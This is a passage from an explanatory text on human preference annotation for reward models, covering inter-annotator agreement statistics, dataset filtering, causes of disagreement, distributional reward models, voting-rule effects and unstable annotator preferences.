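When annotators also record how much better a response is, plain kappa treats "slightly better" against "better" as a full disagreement, just like "much better" in opposite directions. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by size. In the common quadratic version, the cost of a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

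Weighted kappa with quadratic weights penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the penalty is 36 for ratings of −3 and 3, and 4 for ratings of −1 and 1. This suits a measure of preference strength, but it is less suitable for a developer who trains on wins and losses, because weighted kappa can be high when annotators often disagree about which response is better.

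Weighted kappa can vary widely even when plain kappa stays the same. Suppose two annotators each use −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, give identical scores in 60 per cent of comparisons and choose opposite winners in the other 40 per cent. Their plain kappa is 0.47 whichever scores they disagree on. If every disagreement is −1 against 1, the average squared difference between their scores is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The average expected by chance is 10, so weighted kappa is 0.84. If every disagreement is −3 against 3, the average squared difference is 14.4 and weighted kappa is −0.44.

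Weighted kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their scores, because a wide spread raises the cost expected by chance.

### What was removed before kappa reached 0.89

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons of language-model responses to a broad mix of general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. This is far above the figure in the research-report study, but they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement.

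Three to five people judged each comparison on the six-level scale from −3 to 3, which has no zero. If any of them chose "Neither response is valid", the researchers dropped the comparison. Otherwise, they kept only the three annotations that agreed most with each other, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high value.

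Such filtering can produce a high kappa even from random scores. If three annotators pick one of the six levels at random every time, their weighted kappa is 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of three scores, 60 lie within two points, and among those the weighted kappa is 0.83, which is almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale. With five annotators, the two-point rule never removes anything, because at least three of the five must favour the same response and the three levels on one side span only two points.

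The kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference can't establish that its annotators weren't choosing at random, though they certainly weren't. The same team's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference is a better guide because Wang and colleagues published its kappa at each stage of filtering. Keeping the three most similar annotations and dropping comparisons whose annotations were widely spread raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Excluding comparisons with an average near zero as well raised it to 0.878. The HelpSteer3-Preference figure of 0.890 includes comparisons with near-zero averages, so it should be compared with 0.843.

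Within HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual comparisons had the lowest kappa, 0.857, against 0.896 for general requests. That needn't mean that their annotators agreed less. They worked for a different company and gave fewer strong verdicts, so their scores were less spread out. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the average squared disagreement at about 0.83 for multilingual comparisons and 0.87 for general ones. (It is rough because the deviations describe combined scores, not individual annotators' scores.)

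*HelpSteer2* (2024) raised the weighted kappa of its helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. In the process, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations, including some from people who consistently disagreed with others. Excluding such people removes careless annotators, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual tastes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the excluded HelpSteer2 annotations and derived preferences from each person's ratings, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.389. They calculated 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per comparison.

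Lv and colleagues filtered at a different point, before any expert saw the research reports. Reviewers and an AI model discarded reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the best two for each question. This makes every choice harder and should lower agreement. The values of 0.428 and 0.890 are therefore very weak evidence of which group of annotators was more careful.

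### Reported values side by side

In a smaller study, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of replies in dialogues about dementia care, using three possible labels. In another, *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models on three scales called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

| Judgement | People per item | Scale | Removed before calculation | Value |
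|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | 4 | Slight or significant preference, or tie | Nothing | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, from Zhang and colleagues | 3–5 | Difference between two ratings | Nothing | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Research reports, from Lv and colleagues | 3 | Two options | Weak reports, before annotation | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | 3–5 | Six levels | No outliers or wide spreads | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
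| Dementia-care dialogue, from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 3 | Three labels | Nothing reported | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* | Up to 5 | Five-point rating | About half of all annotations | Weighted kappa 0.706 |
| Emotional support, from *What Users Cannot See* | 2 | Ratings | Nothing reported | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | 3 kept of 3–5 | Six levels | Outliers, wide spreads, near-zero averages | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
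| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 kept of 3–5 | Six levels | Outliers, wide spreads, invalid pairs | Weighted kappa 0.890 |

Every value above 0.52 for comparisons comes from filtered data. Among the high values, only the emotional-support ratings do not, and they rest on only 60 items. For Endorse, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the experts' true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial.

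### Whether human agreement limits a reward model

Lv and colleagues call their 71.4 per cent agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the experts' choices. Their model, which writes a rubric for each question and scores the reports against it, picked the majority's choice in 65.7 per cent of new comparisons. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to this bound, and that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous cases.

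A model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. When two experts disagree, either may have made the mistake, so their agreement rate reflects both people's errors. A model's agreement rate with one expert reflects that expert's errors and the model's own, and the model might make fewer errors than a second expert would.

Assume that each comparison has an underlying answer, and that each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

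agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 0.714, then q, the probability that an expert picks the underlying answer, is about 0.83. A model that always found the underlying answer would therefore match any one expert about 83 per cent of the time, well above the supposed limit of 71.4 per cent.

The limit is even higher when the test uses majority votes, as Lv and colleagues' test did. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three experts is right 92 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would score 92 per cent and a fourth expert about 78. The model's 65.7 per cent is therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to the limit, instead of nearly three quarters.

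A model can learn to be right more often than the people who trained it. If experts err independently, their mistakes shift the reward model's scores in different directions, while the underlying preference shifts them the same way each time. With enough comparisons, the mistakes largely cancel out.

*TripScore* (2025) applied the same reasoning to judgements of travel plans with three possible labels. Annotators agreed 71.7 per cent of the time, which implied that each matched the underlying answer 83.9 per cent of the time. As a check, the researchers calculated that, under the same assumptions, three annotators should all agree about 59.2 per cent of the time. The observed figure was 59.0 per cent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with that level of pairwise agreement the figure could not have been below 57.5 per cent. The check is no use for the research reports, because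 with three experts and two options the rate of unanimity follows directly from pairwise agreement, whatever caused the disagreements.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that a right answer exists, that every comparison is equally hard, and that experts make mistakes independently. None of these assumptions holds exactly for long reports. Some pairs are easier to compare than others, and on some the experts may want different things.

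The claim holds at the opposite extreme. Suppose everyone agrees on 42.8 per cent of comparisons, and opinion is evenly divided on the rest. Two experts then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again comes to 71.4 per cent. No model can do better than chance on an even split, so 71.4 per cent is the limit, even against a majority vote. Lv and colleagues have roughly this in mind when they blame ambiguous cases.

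Cases between the two extremes give a ceiling between 71.4 and 92 per cent against the majority of three, as long as the experts judge independently. Agreement between annotators is therefore the lowest possible ceiling, and it is the actual ceiling only if every disagreement comes from an even split.

If most experts believe the same confidently stated but false claim, they agree more but are right less often. A model that learns the same mistake will match their choices very well. The ceiling is on how well a model can predict people's choices, which may differ from how often it is right.

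Models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images and gave the same score in 57.6 per cent of paired judgements. An AI judge matched the majority 67.9 per cent of the time. Its weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than that between any two people. Against individual annotators, however, its kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581, and the average between people was 0.531. The judge was about as reliable as one more person, and much of its apparent advantage came from comparing it with the majority score, which is steadier than an individual's scores.

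*What Users Cannot See* includes a warning against directly comparing agreement between two people with agreement between a judge and an average. On the Endorse scale, the two experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, while two AI judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks, so the AI judges' higher figures don't show that they outperformed the experts. A fair comparison would score each person against the average of the others, and the model against that same average.

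More annotators per comparison would show which account fits the research reports better. Suppose ten experts judged each pair. If they all made independent mistakes at the same rate, they would split five to five on about 1.5 per cent of comparisons. If expert opinion were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, the figure would be about 14 per cent.

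## Why annotators disagree with one another

Suppose two annotators compare the answers about the blue sky and make opposite choices. One of them may have missed the error about drops of water. They may have read the request differently, perhaps with one picturing a child reading alone and the other a parent reading aloud. Or they may have noticed the same things and understood the request the same way, but care about different qualities.

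How a developer should respond to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one annotator missed an error, a fact-check can settle it. An unclear request calls for a question to the user or an answer that covers both readings. If the annotators have different tastes, neither is wrong, and more checking won't make them agree. But all three kinds of disagreement appear in the dataset as one vote for A and one for B.

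### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing one or calling a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a person's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

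They called preferences diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. (Separate ratings often come out equal, which may be one reason for the lower figure.)

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

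| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
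| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. Earlier research found that annotators tend to favour longer responses, but many people prefer shorter ones.

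Annotators can disagree when a prompt is unclear, because two different responses can both be reasonable. For example, one user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. An annotator who wanted an explanation and one who wanted a simulation would choose different responses without either being wrong.

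The rows about safety and refusals mostly reflect which prompts each dataset contains. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, so its annotators often had to decide whether a refusal was right, or which of two refusals was less preachy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75 per cent of the disagreements involved things like length, technical level or how to read an unclear prompt, and that developers are wrong to treat disagreement as noise. Even the disagreements in the errors row aren't all due to annotators' mistakes, because two people can notice the same error and differ on how much it matters.

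This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. Even if an annotator clicked carelessly, or would have chosen differently on another day, a later reader could still find a stylistic difference to explain the choice. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58. The samples are also small enough that individual percentages could easily be off by ten points.

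### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model should score one response well above the other when people agree that it is better, and give the two similar scores when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice for each pair, then tested whether the models did this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

The reward model was about as confident on contested pairs as on uncontested ones. On MultiPref, it gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.798 when annotators' preferences diverged and 0.786 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.722 and 0.751. Each group had fewer than 200 pairs, so the small difference on MultiPref means little.

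Reward models fail to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones partly because majority labels remove the minority's choices before training starts. In theory, training on every annotator's choice should help, because opposite choices pull the two responses' scores together. But the reward model became less confident on all pairs alike, so it seems to have learned that people often disagree but not which pairs they disagree about. Its average probability on MultiPref fell to 0.669 when annotators agreed and 0.663 when they diverged.

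Padmakumar and colleagues found that their reward model followed the estimated split of opinion less closely when several answers could be right (a correlation of 0.572) than when only one was right (0.802).

AI judges' verdicts also fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues asked one judge to compare pairs of responses from the MultiPref dataset and allowed it to declare a tie. It chose a winner in 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed.

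### Giving each response a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts how far people's opinions of a response vary as well as their average opinion. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a normal distribution:

r(A) − r(B) ~ N( μ(A) − μ(B), σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ·σ(A)·σ(B) )

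The last term accounts for one person's tendency to react similarly to two similar responses. During training, ρ is larger when more annotators called a tie.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The same thresholds apply to B with the signs reversed. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each verdict is close to its share among the annotators' verdicts.

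Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people prefer A, 22 per cent call a tie and 2 per cent prefer B. If both are 2, it predicts 57 per cent for A, 13 per cent for a tie and 30 per cent for B. A single-score model with the same one-point gap would make the same prediction in both cases.

To find contested pairs, the researchers looked for a small difference between the means and large standard deviations. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

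On MultiPref, the distributional model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted how many annotators would give each rating scored 0.648, compared with 0.488 for a model that predicted a single rating. The distributional models predicted which response people preferred about as well as the other models did.

Part of the gain comes from comparing against single-score models that did worse than guessing. Another Bradley–Terry model, trained on all the MultiPref choices, scored 0.438. Reversing its ranking, so that a wide gap counted as a sign of disagreement, would have raised the score to 0.562. The distributional model scores only about 0.05 higher than that, and it still puts nearly four in ten pairings in the wrong order.

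A detector this rough can still be useful for choosing what people should look at. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. On six others, one model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost in five of them. A model trained to ask such questions would therefore lose points on this benchmark.

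### Experts and crowdworkers

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref, a design based on the assumption that people within each group don't vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of pairs.

When two people disagree, their majority verdict depends entirely on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs (27.6 per cent) on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. On 9.2 per cent of these, the experts chose one response and the crowdworkers chose the other. If ties count as well, the groups differed on 23.6 per cent.

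Jha calls the 9.2 per cent reversal rate a lower bound, because pairs with unanimous verdicts are probably easier to judge. But the same reversals are only 2.5 per cent of all 10,461 pairs, while one of the tie-breaking rules Jha tried gives a rate of 29.8 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the study didn't compare two pairs of annotators from the same pool. If every annotator, expert or not, had an 82 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response, two pairs of crowdworkers would also name opposite winners in about 9 per cent of the cases where each pair was unanimous. The figure therefore doesn't show that expertise changes people's preferences. Three AI judges matched the crowd's verdicts between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts', which hints at a real difference, but the same pattern could appear if the experts were less consistent.

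Despite the reversals, the experts' and the crowdworkers' choices ranked the six models in the same order. The ranking depends on each model's average win rate, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and switching annotators reverses 92 of them, 50 in its favour and 42 against it, its win rate rises by 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, the actual changes ranged from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 2.8.

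The identical order was also partly luck. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one of the six models would move was 28 per cent. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, that chance would be 86 per cent, and with 20, at least one move would be almost certain.

A reward model learns from the text of each pair, so it can learn differences between annotators that don't show up in the win rates. Suppose crowdworkers accept fluent answers that contain a technical mistake, while experts reject them. If all six models make such mistakes equally often, switching from experts to crowdworkers barely affects the ranking. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would learn to give these answers high scores. Choices reversed at random would do much less harm, because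 they mostly cancel out over many similar pairs. Jha tested only AI judges and describes the claim about reward models as a conjecture.

### Differences between countries and groups

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged controversial ones, and rated the responses on a slider.

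Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and fairly little variation. Their ratings varied widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54.

The ranking of the models also changed with location. One of Mistral's models rose seven places among participants from Africa, and one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia. But even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance. People in different places also asked about different things, but participants disagreed even when the question was the same, for example among seven religious and seven non-religious people who all asked whether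 God exists.

Kirk and colleagues used their American participants to simulate groups of 100 people choosing a model for everyone. When only men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well. When only white people chose, the model tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative group, but it suited non-white people less well. No model came close to satisfying everyone, since even the most popular one was a participant's first choice at most 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

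For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled survey, in which people in different countries judged the same responses. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. For each prompt, they chose between the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 and three others that the researchers had selected to express different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one in between.

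Preferences varied a great deal within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern was much the same across them. The researchers suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, a user's nationality is a poor predictor of what she wants from a wedding toast, although it might matter more for a question about abortion.

The survey probably overstates the variation within countries. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between the two main value scales, a typical American had about three choices left per scale. Scores based on three choices would vary widely even if everyone had the same tastes. The countries differed more clearly in how often people chose the default, from 61 per cent in the United States to 35 per cent in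 India. Translation may explain some of this difference, since Llama wrote all the responses in English and translators then put them into the other languages.

Annotators can disagree about values only if the responses they compare express different ones. In one study, four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included one expressing traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. When the model was asked to write four responses with diverse values all at once, this rose to 60 per cent. High agreement in a dataset may therefore mean only that the annotators were choosing between responses with similar values.

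The researchers used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so the split of opinion on each is visible.

### Pooling a divided vote

If 60 per cent of people always prefer response A and 40 per cent always prefer B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if each person chose A 60 per cent of the time.

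These situations call for different treatment. Someone who chooses A 60 per cent of the time is nearly indifferent, so she loses little if the model always gives her A. If the model always gives A to the divided population, 40 per cent of people get the response they like less.

Reinforcement learning tends to turn a small lead into near certainty. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reward r is therefore higher for A by ln 1.5. In the formula behind DPO, the best model under a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model weights each response's original probability by e^(r/β). If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 1, the model produces A 60 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model produces A 98 per cent of the time.

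If 60 per cent of people prefer response A and 40 per cent prefer response B, a model that picks at random in those proportions gives people their preferred response 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always producing A would raise that to 60 per cent. To do better still, the model would need information about who is asking.

### Majority labels

Many developers collect several judgements of each pair and train on the majority's choice. This works well when annotators disagree because they make independent errors, since the majority is then right more often than a single annotator.

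When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote exaggerates the consensus. If 60 per cent of people prefer response A, a majority of three random annotators will choose A 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 68 per cent. With a large enough panel, the majority will almost always choose A, even though people remain just as divided. A developer could reasonably use majority labels for factual accuracy and keep the individual choices for tone, but annotators would have to judge the two separately.

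### The Borda count

Training on every individual choice avoids this exaggeration, but it still amounts to a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

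Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to none. The Borda counts are

A: (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%
B: (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%
C: (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

B therefore gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A's. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but 60 per cent actually prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

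B's win may not be a bad outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice, whereas two of the five annotators like A least. But B wins only because C is in the comparison. Without C, A would win by three votes to two, so a developer can change the winner by adding a response that nobody likes best.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour A falsely claim to like B least, B's count falls to 40 per cent and A wins. Paid annotators have little to gain from this, but users who know that their feedback shapes a product might try it.

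Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of users prefer answers without it, so the reward model gives answers that include it a lower score.

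The votes would be the same if the Pell Grant information were worth only 1 point to those students, but leaving it out would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons alone. The ranking is correct if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant information breaks this condition because it matters far more to some people than the alternatives do. Developers could ask annotators to rate how strongly they feel, but people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate.

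### Using distributional rewards

A developer who knows that a response is divisive can have someone review it, remove the pair from training or penalise the response for the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the penalty with their distributional model, which they trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labelling which were which. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

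An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreaks. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, this fell to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons about helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. (The test covered the reward model's scores, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.)

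This kind of caution works for jailbreaks because the people who object to a harmful answer, or the criteria it fails, usually deserve priority. It would make things worse in the Pell Grant example. There, the low end of the range comes from wealthy students who find the grant information annoying, so a cautious model would leave that information out. The predicted range shows only that people disagree, and someone still has to decide whose view should count.

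### Personalisation

If the model could predict each user's preferences, it could give A to the 60 per cent who prefer it and B to the rest. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can predict individual preferences in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 100 judgements each on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They then gave an AI model up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and had it predict how she would judge new pairs.

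In the best of the many set-ups tested, predictions of an annotator's choices were 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those of an AI judge given no information about that annotator. The annotators' spoken explanations of their earlier choices improved accuracy most, while records of how they had used the interface often reduced it.

He and colleagues also found that people whose choices were far from the consensus were harder to predict. A pooled score serves these people worst, so personalisation may help least those who need it most. Personalisation also requires data that most users never provide, since few people explain their choices aloud.

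Some preferences are also poor targets for personalisation. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want a model to seem human, despite evidence that this can be harmful, and people whose wishes conflict with the interests of others. A chatbot can safely adapt the length of its answers to each user, but it shouldn't tell a user that drops of water make the sky blue just because she preferred that explanation before.

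## Whether a recorded choice reflects a stable preference

A developer can learn which of two responses an annotator prefers only if the annotator has a preference. If she picks response B today but would pick response A on Friday for no reason she could give, her choice of B is a poor guide to what she wants. Developers can't detect this in most preference datasets because each annotator sees a given comparison only once.

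Lambert and colleagues trace the problem to the origins of reinforcement learning, which engineers developed for tasks such as games and machine control, where the same action in the same situation earns the same reward. People's preferences, however, drift as they gain experience. Lambert and colleagues also mention behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist except as a convenient way to describe people's habits, norms and duties.

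### The argument that there may be no preference to record

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this doubt to training data. They write that standard RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the choices of people who disagree recovers the right answer. Researchers who study disagreement have mostly questioned the last of these assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward model, for example, allows for different tastes but still treats each choice as a real preference.

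According to Ghafouri and colleagues, research on surveys and decisions has found that people often answer without an opinion, form one while answering, or understand the question differently from one another, especially when it concerns values. The researchers argue that if annotators do the same, developers should find out which choices express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They still expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better.

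A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator might similarly have no preference between two replies to a user who says goodbye, one ending "Take care!" and the other "Have a good day!" She has to click on one, and if she sees the pair again next week, she may well click on the other even though her tastes haven't changed.

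A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic, who had studied preference reversals with Sarah Lichtenstein, described such preferences in 1995. Suppose a user asks whether a controversial musician is a good role model. One response sets out his record without giving a verdict, and the other says no. An annotator may choose the blunt response if she has just read several evasive ones, but the balanced response if she has just read several preachy ones. Each choice reflects something she cares about but doesn't reliably predict what she will choose next time.

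Annotators can also have stable preferences but interpret the criterion differently. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test for the third time. One response lists common mistakes, and the other consoles her. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses the list, while one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive chooses the consolation. Each would choose the same way next week, so repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal that they interpret the word differently. The developer would have to ask them what they thought it meant. If their interpretations did differ, the developer should rewrite the instructions, whereas a difference in taste might call for personalisation.

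### Repeated and reworded ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these cases in PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues' participants rated responses on a slider, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers called a person's ratings of two very similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

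PRISM reports 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings where the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, and four to errors such as careless reading. In one of those errors, a participant gave 91 points to a model that had only repeated the prompt. In the remaining case, they thought the participant had a genuine view that hadn't settled yet.

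This classification is mostly guesswork, because the researchers had to infer from the texts whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about them. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which they take as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they had used the type of content to help classify the cases, so this pattern was to be expected.

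PRISM participants rated several opening responses side by side, which may explain why the "Hello" ratings differ. The same greeting could get a high score next to dull responses and a low one next to a livelier response, so someone with stable preferences could give all three ratings.

The 44 cases can't show how common instability is either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. More broadly, among similar items in PRISM, 20 per cent of pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis, but about 55 per cent in a check that applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool.

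PluriHarms tested whether wording affects ratings, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5 per cent for a harmless pair about the education of bank executives and 24 per cent for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one participant rated 100 and 0.

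A single researcher judged the reactor prompts equivalent, which is debatable. The first is a request for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second is a request for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Participants rated the first request about 15 points more harmful on average. They may have been reacting to the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have thought one request sounded more like sabotage.

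### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled verdict more permissive instead of cancelling out.

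However, "inconsistency" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

Someone who rates a request for self-harm methods 100 and a question about supporting a friend 5 gets a high inconsistency score, even if she would give the same ratings next month. She also has a lower average rating, and so appears more permissive, than someone who rates every prompt about self-harm 90 and gets the lowest possible inconsistency score. The link between inconsistency and permissiveness may therefore mean only that people who distinguish between prompts find some of them harmless.

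In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority's verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the figure of 18.6 per cent. Removing half of the annotators at random might also have changed some borderline verdicts. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, so their results don't show whether filtering would improve one.

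### Repeated comparisons

A person's use of a rating scale can drift even if she would still rank the responses in the same order, so showing people the same comparison twice is a more direct test of whether their preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, a model had written one response with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

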